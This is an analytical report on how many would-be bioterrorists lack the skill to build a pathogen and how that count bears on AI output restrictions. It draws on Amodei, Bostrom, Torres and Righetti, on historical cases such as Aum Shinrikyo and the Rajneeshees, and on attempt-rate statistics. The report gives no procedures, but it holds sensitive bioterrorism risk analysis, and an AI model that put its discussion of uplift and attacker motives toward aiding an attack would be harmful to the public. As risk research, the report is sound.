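# How many people want to cause mass death but cannot build a pathogen, and whether the number matters for AI policy

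## The question and its background

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism, or a poison made by one, to kill or frighten people. Successful attacks are very rare. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the number of attacks in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen. The deadliest attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

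An attack requires someone who both wants to carry it out and is able to. As long as hardly anyone had the ability, the number of people who wanted to attack made little practical difference. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may change that, because a model that can guide a beginner through laboratory work could give that person the ability. This report uses "motivated novice" to mean someone who would work towards killing on a mass scale with a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) but lacks the skill to make one. Nobody knows how many motivated novices there are, but AI companies and governments are now deciding how much help with biology a model should give, and the right answer depends a good deal on that number.

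Only a contagious pathogen can start an epidemic, which is the main way one person or a handful of people could cause millions of deaths. Anthrax is not contagious, so the death toll from an attack depends on how much material the attacker released and how many people it reached. A contagious virus passes from victim to victim, and if each one infects more than one other person on average, the outbreak grows with no further effort from the attacker. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a risk assessment for the research organisation GovAI, therefore covers only epidemics set off by individuals or very small groups and leaves anthrax to a separate analysis.

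### Amodei's argument

The best-known statement of the worry is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), in which Dario Amodei sets out the dangers he expects from very capable AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His argument about biology has four premises, some better supported than others.

He starts from the premise that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that only a small number of highly trained people have the ability. A "disturbed loner" may manage a school shooting but probably could not build a nuclear weapon or cause a plague. Few people on either side of the dispute would disagree.

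The next premise is that the people with the ability seldom have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei grants that there are exceptions, and names the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years; the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters; and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them attacked with a contagious agent. Amodei also admits that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the premise, though he thinks he can explain it.

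Amodei argues that a sufficiently good model could raise almost anybody to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. Part of what the model would supply is information. He says that Google never offered certain key steps, and that by the end of 2023 models were already going beyond what a search could give for some parts of the process. But a beginner also lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. According to Transformer, biology textbooks will not teach a theatre student to measure out a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it, or to work out why an experiment failed. Amodei worries about a model that stays with the user for weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong, much as a support line helps a customer who knows nothing about computers.

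Researchers call the effect Amodei describes "uplift", meaning the increase in a person's chance of success from using a model, compared with the other tools available. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. How much this matters depends on the starting chance. Tripling a chance of one in five makes success more likely than failure, but tripling a chance of one in ten thousand raises it only to three in ten thousand. He also says that models without safeguards are probably close to being able to take someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one in biology, through the whole process. His argument, however, depends on models being able to do the same for a disturbed loner who lacks discipline, and who would need more help than a science graduate.

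Independent evidence on this premise was mixed when the essay came out. Transformer describes a test from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, with troubleshooting questions written to probe hands-on knowledge of virology. OpenAI's o3, a spring 2025 model, outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit only because they need years of practice to hold so many scattered details in mind and connect them, whereas a model can hold them all at once. But another non-profit, Active Site, found little benefit from AI when it gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks. Some had a mid-2025 model and others had only the internet. Just 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the trial is better evidence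 that bench work is hard for beginners than that AI cannot teach it.

The last premise is Amodei's fear that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would sooner or later use it. He says he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people and a few years. He gives no figure for the size of the group. His main support is a comparison with school shootings, a crime that takes little ability and that people of little ability do commit. He says the best objection is that such people may never choose a pathogen or may lack the patience to make one, but he considers it too flimsy to rely on.

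This is the weakest of the four premises as it stands. "Sooner or later" is true of any rate above zero. A government weighing the cost of a rule needs to know whether the phrase means one serious attempt in five years or one in five hundred, and it cannot learn that from the essay.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the system he built the most powerful and popular one for global business. Anthropic also limits what its models will produce. Such output restrictions include training models to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous answers, and opening certain functions only to verified users. Amodei writes that for some models the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users, and he worries that competitors will save the money by going without. He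 eventually wants legislation. He acknowledges that some other companies run classifiers too, but a law that bound every company would end the cost advantage of those that do not. A warning about what a product can do is also a kind of advertisement for it. On the other hand, Anthropic already pays for the restrictions without a law requiring them. These interests do not make the premises false, but evidence on the fourth premise is worth more if it comes from outside the industry.

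### The argument from rarity

Sceptics start from the fact that people who already have the ability to carry out a biological attack have seldom used it. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Many more people have advanced training now than in 2001, yet no biological attack in the country has since killed as many people as that year's anthrax letters. Batalis concludes that having the skills does not necessarily lead to wanting to use them. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people don't want to do it: "They're busy." If skill were the only thing missing, attacks should have become more common as skill spread. They have not, so perhaps few people want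 to carry them out.

This observation counts less against Amodei than it first seems to, because his own second premise is that skilled people hardly ever want mass death. The disagreement is over whether the same is true of everybody else. Amodei thinks the long training for a doctorate filters out impulsive and unstable people, so the good behaviour of biologists is a poor guide to the behaviour of people who could never have finished one. A sceptic can reply that this filtering effect is a guess, and that the wish to cause an epidemic may be just as rare among people without that training.

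Even the sceptic's reply does not bring the number of motivated novices close to zero. At the present rate, 25 years of American biology doctorates come to about a quarter of a million people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million forms a serious wish to cause an epidemic each year. That would produce one such biologist every four years, and if most of them changed their minds or failed, the public record would look much as it does now. The same rate among the more than 260 million American adults would produce about 260 people a year. A quarter of a million biologists is too small a sample to show whether the wish is absent or just extremely rare in a population a thousand times larger.

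The sample is even smaller than the count of doctorates suggests, since a PhD in ecology or neuroscience does not teach anyone to build a virus. Batalis told Transformer that investigators of cyberattacks have an enormous number of successes and failures to study, but that there have been so few biological attacks that it is really hard to say whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. The argument from rarity still shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a large group of would-be mass killers is waiting for the means. They need evidence beyond the fact that some people would like to hurt others.

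### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry predates chatbots. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. He foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei took the title of his section on biology from that phrase, although he thinks Joy's remedy of giving up whole areas of technology is too pessimistic. Joy's argument was about the means of causing harm, and he assumed that the extreme individuals existed.

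Others asked whether people in general were becoming less dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has declined over the long run as societies have grown more moral. The security technologist Bruce Schneier replied in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. If he is right, a falling murder rate is little reason to worry less about epidemics. Pinker also bet $400 against the astronomer Martin Rees's prediction that terrorism or error involving biology would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled.

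Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that scholars of human extinction had studied the weapons closely but had hardly studied the people who might use them. Torres imagined two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World A is still safer, because its citizens are pacifists and World B's are psychopaths. Any estimate of risk therefore has to cover both the agent and the tool. Torres added that most terrorists would be poor candidates for destroying the world, because their causes need survivors. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. A count of known terrorists would therefore be a bad substitute for a count of people who want mass death.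 How bad depends on the scale of killing, since a group may want thousands of deaths without wanting everyone dead.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and argues that hundreds of cities would be destroyed. He reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan of extortion or curiosity, and that among billions of people even a very small chance yields many individuals. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world population of about eight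 billion.

Bostrom bases that figure on reflection about human diversity and cites no data for it. The figure covers people who would use a weapon they could assemble with almost no trouble. Someone who would use such a weapon on impulse may not be willing to spend months on a failing experiment, so the apocalyptic residual could be much larger than the number of motivated novices. Bostrom's definition also excludes some motivated novices, such as a person who wants to kill a hundred thousand people but has no interest in ending civilisation.

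### Why a head count is not yet a risk

The number of motivated novices matters only in combination with their chance of success, since a thousand could all fail, but a single one who succeeds might kill millions. To estimate the yearly likelihood of an epidemic, Righetti multiplies the number of people at a given level of education by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom nobody would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. He then multiplies that likelihood by the number of deaths an epidemic might cause.

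Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people try each year, that one in a thousand of them manages to make a virus, that half of those escape the police, and that one in five of the resulting attacks becomes an epidemic. The expected rate is then 0.01 epidemics a year, or one a century. If an AI model raised the laboratory success rate to one in a hundred, the expected rate would rise to one epidemic a decade. If only one person tried each year, the same tenfold uplift would raise the rate from one epidemic in ten thousand years to one in a thousand. An output restriction that cancelled the uplift would be equally effective in both cases, but it would prevent nine epidemics a century in the first and fewer than one in a thousand years in the second, because fewer people would be trying.

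This seems to conflict with Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so nobody knows how many willing users it would take to ruin civilisation. It might take one or thousands. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the group changes the odds only slightly. A halving is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range spanning three orders and 5 per cent of a range spanning six.

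The conflict depends mostly on how easy the technology is to use. Torres gives an example about accidents that has the same structure. If 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99 per cent. With 250 people, it is still 92 per cent. If each person's chance were instead one in a million, the total for 500 people would be 0.05 per cent, and halving the group would halve the risk almost exactly. The risk is therefore almost proportional to the number of people when each is very likely to fail, and depends less on that number as success becomes easier. In the Active Site trial, more than nine in ten novices could not finish the core tasks, with or without a model, which suggests that success was still far from easy for beginners in mid-2025.

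## Deciding who is counted

Published figures for the United States can differ by a factor of millions, depending on which are compared, and this is a problem if the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people trying. Bostrom's guess of more than one person in a million would give at least 260 American adults. Righetti estimates that about 450,000 Americans might endorse beliefs that could justify an epidemic, and that about 0.1 Americans a year, or one a decade, would seriously try to cause one. These figures hardly contradict each other, because they count different people. Bostrom had in mind anyone who would use a weapon that took almost no effort. Righetti's larger figure counts people who might tell a pollster that humanity deserves a pandemic, and his smaller one counts only people who would work on causing one for at least a month.

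### The conditions

A motivated novice wants to cause mass death, accepts that people on their own side may die, acts on the wish, has the money and freedom to try, and lacks the skill to build a pathogen. Each condition excludes many people and requires a decision about where to draw the line.

Counting only people who want mass death excludes most terrorists. Many kill to draw attention to a cause or to force concessions from a government, and as Righetti points out, a bombing or an assassination may serve those goals better and much more easily. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, which includes the 2009 swine flu as well as COVID-19. Setting the threshold at human extinction would leave almost nobody in the group, while 10,000 deaths includes some people with political aims, since their cause could survive that many deaths.

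A contagious disease can't be limited to 10,000 deaths or to one country, so anyone who chooses one has to accept that it may kill their family, comrades and fellow believers. This removes from the count many people who would be glad to see a great number of their enemies dead. Righetti also gives a counterargument, that people who act alone have fewer allies and fewer people they think of as their own, so they have less to hold them back.

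Requiring people to act on the wish probably excludes more of them than any other condition. Righetti distinguishes someone who tells a survey that a pandemic would be good, someone who would press a button to start one, and someone who would take real steps to build a pathogen without any prompting. He counts only the third group, and he requires at least one month of serious, sustained effort in a year, because the laboratory work alone takes at least that long. The threshold is sensible, but it depends on how long the work takes now. If better tools cut the work to a week, some people who fall short of a month today would become dangerous with no change in what they want.

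Money matters because lone actors have to pay for their own equipment. Righetti cites expert estimates that this would cost $10,000 to $100,000, and assumes that about 60 per cent of Americans with a science or engineering degree could afford it, compared with 30 per cent of other Americans. Freedom means that the person is not in prison or supervised too closely to begin. It should not cover the chance that the police discover the attempt later, because Righetti's formula deducts that chance at a separate step, and deducting it twice would make the estimate too low.

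Motivated novices differ from people who are already dangerous in that they lack skill. Stopping a chatbot from explaining something makes little difference to an expert who already knows it. But skill varies continuously, and researchers can't observe it across a whole population. Righetti sorts people by their university degrees, partly because good data on degrees exist, and he says wealth or a person's capacity to get things done could be used instead. Any such measure will misclassify some people, such as novices who learn quickly or graduates who are clumsy.

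People who fail one of these conditions may still be dangerous. Someone might make a pathogen to blackmail a government, without wanting to release it, and then lose control of it. Torres argues that if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, accidents could be an even greater threat than deliberate attacks. These risks need separate estimates, because nobody can infer the number of careless people from the number of murderous ones.

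### Stock and flow

Righetti's figure of 450,000 Americans is a stock, the number of people who hold such beliefs at a given moment. The 0.1 is a flow, the number of serious attempts in a given year. Divided, the two figures imply about one serious attempt a year for every 4.5 million people who hold such beliefs.

Righetti is far less sure of the flow of attempts than of the stock of believers. His estimate of the stock ranges from 100,000 to a million, a factor of ten, while his estimate of the flow ranges from 0.006 to 1.6 attempts a year, a factor of more than 250. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how many believers would act, which a better survey of beliefs would do little to reduce. The stock estimate is also less reliable than its range suggests, because he derived it partly from the sizes of online communities, which include people who are joking or trolling, and did not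 require anyone counted to approve of violence.

Another kind of stock is the number of people working on an attempt at this moment. If ten people began each year and each gave up after six months, about five would be at work at any one time. Police would want that number when planning investigations.

A government deciding on output restrictions needs to know the flow. A restriction has drawbacks every year, such as the expense of running classifiers and the honest biologists it turns away, so its benefit has to be measured per year as well. The most useful figure would be the number of novices worldwide who, in a given year, would spend at least a month on an attempt if they believed a model could get them through the work. The count has to be worldwide because people in many countries use the same models and an epidemic crosses borders. It has to include people who would try if they believed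 a model could help because past records mostly show how many people tried when a beginner had little hope of succeeding. The stock is still useful as a rough guide to how far the flow could rise if acting on the wish became much easier.

Organisations need a separate count. A rate per million people makes sense for individuals who each decide for themselves, but a cult with thousands of members and one weapons programme is making one attempt, and a single leader may decide whether it happens. Righetti's definition of lone actors therefore covers groups of up to five people who take no direction from an organisation or a state. Organisations can also have far more money and expertise. Aum Shinrikyo could recruit scientists, and it spent around $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate Righetti cites. He concentrates on lone actors partly because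 they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference.

FJehn (2026) argues in *Who shapes global risk?* that writers on catastrophic risk pay too much attention to individuals. The review cites a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, in which weak actors are more numerous but powerful ones are more likely to complete every step of a biological attack. In their model, most of the present risk from malicious actors comes from people inside well-resourced institutions. That may well be right about the total risk, but it is a weaker objection to counting lone actors when the aim is to restrict chatbots, because a state laboratory needs a chatbot's help much less. Sandberg and Nelson also accept that the balance could change if the steps became much easier.

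### Torres's types

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) is the fullest attempt to describe who might want to end humanity. Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every citizen had one. To press a button that killed everybody, a person would have to be both suicidal, meaning they don't value their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning they want every other human to die. Ending civilisation but leaving survivors would not require both. Torres's writings from that year describe four types of people, apart from machines and states.

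Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. History has plenty of violent groups with such beliefs, but few that wanted everyone dead. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves, while Aum Shinrikyo attacked other people and expected its own members to survive. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. FJehn adds the case of James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia and believed a race war would bring about the Second Coming. FJehn also cites the scholar Justin Meggitt's warning that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces false positives. In groups such as Islamic State, talk of the end times comes and goes with the group's fortunes, and leaders use it to recruit and keep members.

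Some radical environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without people. Nearly all environmental movements are peaceful, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to die out, rejects both violence and coercion. According to FJehn, the Gaia Liberation Front's declared mission is to extinguish all humans, though FJehn mentions no attack by the group. The clearest violent case in Torres's paper is James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded programmes that would discourage people from having children. Police snipers killed him. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would have ended humanity without directly killing anyone.

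Negative utilitarians believe the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to call for the destruction of humanity, because people who do not exist cannot suffer. There is little evidence that anyone would act on this argument. FJehn considers it confined to a few academic philosophers, but groups it with efilism, which has already inspired one bombing. Efilism is a form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring children into the world.

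Torres calls the remaining type idiosyncratic actors, people with a personal grievance and no shared doctrine, and thinks this type arguably has the most potential members. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and Harris had written in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. Torres also includes Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who drove an armoured bulldozer through his Colorado town in 2004 after a zoning dispute. Some residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died.

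The typology lists motives, but it can't be turned into a number without evidence about how common each motive is. The button test also sets a very low bar, because pressing a button takes no time. Torres's confident "yes" on behalf of Harris and Klebold is an inference from what they did to one school. Sorting people by ideology assumes that the ideology came first, and a count of believers would miss attackers without a clear one. Righetti suspects that many lone attackers want the violence and find a justification afterwards. His example is Thomas Matthew Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 with no clear political motive.

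### Seven cases

The table applies the conditions to some well-known cases. None clearly meets every condition, so anyone estimating the number of motivated novices from history has to decide which near misses to include.

| Case | Wants mass death | Accepts indiscriminate killing | A month's work on an epidemic | Money and freedom | Lacks the skill | Lone actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Disputed | Of outsiders | Partly: known attacks used agents that do not spread | Yes | No | No |
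| Rajneeshees | No | Harmed strangers at random | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bruce Ivins (if guilty) | No | To a small extent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ted Kaczynski | Unclear | Unclear | No | Money doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda and Islamic State | Of enemies | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Palm Springs bomber | Probably | Probably | No | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Online writer | In words | In words | No | Unknown | Usually | Yes |

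Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case to classify. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, the cult wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, from which its leader, Asahara Shoko, would emerge as a new Christ. On that account, it certainly wanted mass death. But the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack, some of them in prison, and concluded that they had not aimed to annihilate humanity. In FJehn's summary of his findings, they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and hoped to survive it, rebuild and hold power in Japan. In both accounts, the cult's leader or members would survive. That might have put them off a contagious weapon, although people who believe they have special protection may fear contagion less. Aum also had trained scientists and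 far more than five people, so it was neither a novice nor a lone actor.

The Rajneeshees were a religious group with a commune in Oregon. In 1984, members contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with bacteria that cause food poisoning. The online essay *my best 11,600-word guess* reports that they aimed to incapacitate voters before a county election, and that they poisoned 751 people, 45 of whom were hospitalized. They were willing to harm strangers at random with a pathogen, but making people ill was enough for their goal of winning the election. It is somewhat unclear how far they might have gone, because the authorities later discovered that the group had also looked into lethal agents.

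Bruce Ivins's guilt is still contested, as the same essay notes. If he did send the anthrax letters, his motive, according to Righetti, was to win political support for continuing his anthrax vaccine research. That goal required public alarm, not mass death. He was also an expert who needed nobody to teach him, so he fails two of the conditions for being counted.

Ted Kaczynski wanted industrial civilisation to collapse. Torres says he would probably have pressed a button to bring this about, though his objective was neither suicide nor omnicide. The collapse would kill a great many people, and whoever is counting must judge whether accepting those deaths amounts to wanting them. Righetti reports that people cite Kaczynski as someone who might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been within his reach. He was patient, worked alone and had no training in biology, which makes him one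 of the closest cases in the table to a motivated novice. But he sent bombs to chosen targets and lived in a cabin on very little money.

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have wanted to kill large numbers of their enemies, but they have also wanted Muslims to survive and rule. Righetti notes that both directed their scientists to weapons that do not spread from person to person. Torres is inconsistent about Islamic State. *Agential Risks* lists it among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, because of its prophecies about a final battle in Syria, but Torres's article four months later says that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plans for the Middle East. Islamic State's choice of weapons fits the later view better. A person inspired by either group but acting alone might choose differently, and would belong in a count of lone actors. Righetti gives Omar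 Mateen as an example of a jihadist with no formal links to Islamic State.

The Palm Springs bomber attacked a fertility clinic in California in 2025, and FJehn names efilism as the ideology behind the attack. Someone who took that ideology to its conclusion could welcome the end of humanity and would have no group they wanted to spare. The attacker, however, used a conventional bomb against one building, which is far from trying to start an epidemic. A researcher counting serious attempts would leave him out, but could reasonably include him in a count of people who might have tried if starting an epidemic had been easy.

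Some people write online that humanity should end but don't try to end it themselves. Righetti quotes one from Torres's research who calls humans the only evil animal and wants somebody else to act: "I email the president weekly and beg him to push the button". Such people probably make up nearly all of any count that starts from beliefs, and most of them will never do more than write. This kind of writing can be a warning sign, since Harris wrote about killing mankind before he attacked his school, but it is a poor way to tell which writers will act.

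In practice, researchers include people who fall just outside the criteria. Righetti picks out Kaczynski, Harris and Aum's Seiichi Endo as the closest parallels in one of Torres's lists, and adds Ivins. But Endo belonged to an organisation that Righetti's own definition of a lone actor excludes, and Ivins's suspected motive was not mass death. Removing both would cut Righetti's list from four people to two.

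## Counting from recorded attempts

The most direct way to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic is to count those who have tried and divide by the number who might have. This gives an attempt rate, the number of people per million in a group who make a serious attempt, lasting a month or more, in a given year. Because attempts are so rare, researchers count in person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year. For example, ten attempts among 20 million people over 50 years would be ten in a billion person-years, or 0.01 per million people a year.

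The method needs a complete list of attempts, which nobody has. The best public substitutes are a survey of twentieth-century cases by W. Seth Carus and a database at the University of Maryland.

### What the records contain

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, tried to find every case in open sources in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. By the February 2001 revision, he had investigated 269 allegations and confirmed 180. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes, mostly anthrax hoaxes by people he could not identify. In 21 cases someone obtained an agent and used it, in 12 someone obtained one without using it, and in 10 someone only took an interest in one.

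Ordinary criminals were behind 16 of the 21 cases of use, and terrorist groups were behind the other five. Of those five, Carus could verify illness only in the Rajneeshees' attack. He names two groups that clearly wanted mass murder, Aum Shinrikyo and RISE. Steven Pera and Allan Schwander formed RISE to kill most of the human race so that it could start again. Carus's table of motives lists four terrorist cases under mass murder but gives the total as three, so the count of the most relevant cases is slightly uncertain. He concludes that there is "abundant evidence" of people who wanted to inflict mass casualties with biological agents, and that they lacked the capability, so the number of motivated novices has not always been zero.

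The Maryland database covers events since 1990 in which terrorists and other violent non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti used an edition with 581 events, which he treats as attempts to obtain a weapon. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and individuals were responsible for 48 of the 130. Toxins are poisons that cannot spread from one victim to the next, and only 13 of the 48 involved any other kind of biological agent.

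A slightly newer edition of the database has 593 events up to 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that 22 per cent (about 132) were biological, and that half of those involved a toxin. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of these were biological. The database contains no attempted or completed biological attack since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin. Most of the other 309 events are plots that failed or that the police stopped, which general terrorism databases tend to leave out. *Breaking taboos* notes that 433 of the 181,691 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2017, about one in 400, involved the kinds of weapons this database covers, and that this count misses plots.

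The Maryland researchers also deliberately leave some people out of their database. An earlier version covered only ideological incidents and excluded criminal and personal motives (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci 2014). The current one includes a crime only if there is some reason to suspect ideology. But Torres thought that people with a private grievance and no doctrine were arguably the largest group of potential mass killers. According to Binder, four of the five toxin attacks on American presidents since 2012 are missing from the main database because they were plainly criminal. His team has since begun a separate database of criminal events, with 71 so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals carried out 87 per cent of them. Every biological event in it involved a toxin, so the team has not yet found a criminal case of anyone working on a contagious agent.

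### How a case enters the record

Binder's team used only public sources and did not interview investigators. A case therefore reaches the database only if somebody discovers it, an official or a court makes it public, and a reporter or researcher writes it down.

Cases are often discovered by luck. In September 2026 a resident of an apartment complex in East Cleveland, Ohio, called 911 about gunshots. Officers found nobody shot, but a man came out of his apartment with a machete. After a standoff, he told an officer he was making ricin, a plant toxin, in his refrigerator. News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case* reports that the local police had never heard of him, although he had gone to prison for trying to blow up a bridge in 2012 and was still under federal supervision. A grand jury has indicted him on charges that carry up to 15 years in prison, according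 to WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026). The police could not say what he meant to do with the ricin.

CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists similar cases. In 2011 a coffee can of ricin turned up in a foreclosed house in Ohio, and the former owner admitted that he had made it ten years earlier. In 2008 a small amount turned up in a Las Vegas hotel room about a week after its occupant went to hospital with breathing problems. There might be no record of either man if the first had not lost his house and the second had not fallen ill.

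Prosecution records also include people who do not belong in the count. In April 2026 a postdoctoral researcher at Indiana University was sentenced to just over four months for smuggling biological material into the United States. Townhall's *Chinese Researcher Sentenced to Prison for Smuggling E. coli DNA into U.S* (2026) quotes the prosecutor calling this kind of conduct a very serious threat to public safety, but describes no plan to hurt anyone. HSToday carried the announcement of a similar smuggling charge in Detroit, but involving a dangerous pathogen. Hoaxes are still common too. FOX 4's *67-year-old sentenced to federal prison for mailing threatening letters* reported that a Texas prisoner got more than 17 years in September 2026 for mailing white powder and death threats to judges. None of these cases involved an alleged attempt to start an epidemic, so simply counting prosecutions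 involving biological material would give a number with little bearing on the question.

The chance that a case becomes public varies widely between countries. Of the 541 people in Maryland's separate database of perpetrators, 35 per cent operated in the United States, and Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts are unusually open. China reported 22 events in 1998, all by one group, and only two in the other 34 years.

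Some cases become known only years later. The Rajneeshees poisoned the salad bars in 1984, but according to Carus the first official account appeared in 1997. He once thought that only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, but further research changed the count to 19 of 27. The Maryland database has also gained older cases. *Pick Your POICN* introduced an edition with 517 events up to 2017. No year since then has had more than ten, so at least six of the 76 events added since must be older cases that researchers had missed.

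### From cases to a rate

Righetti considers whether the person in each recorded case would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. He concludes that, over 30 years, about two people with science degrees might have switched to a contagious agent. He divides two by about 200 million person-years to get a rate of 0.01 per million a year, or one attempt a year for every hundred million graduates.

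The number of person-years looks too small. Righetti estimates that about 20 million American science and engineering graduates could afford an attempt, which over 30 years makes 600 million person-years. Two cases would then give a rate of about 0.003 per million person-years.

In his appendix, he gets 0.01 per million another way. He takes the 13 individuals who pursued something other than a toxin, assumes that half had degrees, and divides 6.5 by 630 million person-years. This corrects the denominator, but it still counts people who sought a non-toxin agent and would never have wanted an epidemic. Another estimate in the appendix uses a review of cases from 1970 to 2024 by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who judged about 2.5 of them relevant. This gives one in 450 million, or roughly 0.002 per million. The two estimates use the same kind of evidence but differ by a factor of five, even before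 adjusting for missing cases.

A bigger problem is that Hadshar's list consists of organisations, most of them not American, while the 20 million graduates are individual Americans. Her one strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, and the weaker ones include RISE, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Righetti's definition of a lone actor excludes nearly all of them. Dividing the number of mostly foreign organisations by the number of American graduates does not give a proper rate for either group.

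The assumption about degrees is also weakly supported. Righetti could find no information on education for about half of the 13, so the assumption rests on six or seven people. The Maryland database of perpetrators also lacks education data for 393 of its 541 people. Chance also has a large effect on counts this low. If researchers observe two cases in 30 years, the long-run average could reasonably be from 0.2 to 7 cases per 30 years (again a calculation, from the usual 95 per cent interval for a count of two).

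Righetti knows that the records are incomplete. He argues that counting undocumented cases would raise the rate, that counting only people who want to engineer a virus would lower it, and that the two effects roughly cancel. They may, but he has no measurement of either, and both could be large.

### What an empty record can show

The two cases are people who might have switched. If only actual attempts at an epidemic count, the public record seems to contain no American lone actors with science degrees. Perhaps the nearest case is Larry Wayne Harris, who had links to white-supremacist groups and obtained plague bacteria. Carus notes that Harris claimed to be working on treatments, and that investigators found no evidence of a worse purpose.

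A count of zero limits how high the true rate can be, although it does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *r* attempts per person-year, the expected number of attempts over *n* person-years is *rn*. If people decide independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one attempt with a probability of more than 95 per cent, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

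Righetti's 200 million person-years give an upper bound of 0.015 per million a year for American science graduates. The comparison group is people with a wet-lab biology PhD, meaning a doctorate based on laboratory work with living material. Righetti puts their number at about 150,000, so five years of observation gives 0.75 million person-years and an upper bound of 4 per million a year. The 200 million person-years for graduates cover only ten years, so the table also shows both groups over the same 30 years. All these figures are calculated from Righetti's population figures and assume that neither group changed in size and that every attempt became public.

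| Group and period | Person-years | Upper bound, per million a year | Upper bound, attempts a year in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates, 10 years | 200 million | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| Science graduates, 30 years | 600 million | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs, 5 years | 0.75 million | 4 | 0.6 |
| Wet-lab biology PhDs, 30 years | 4.5 million | 0.7 | 0.1 |

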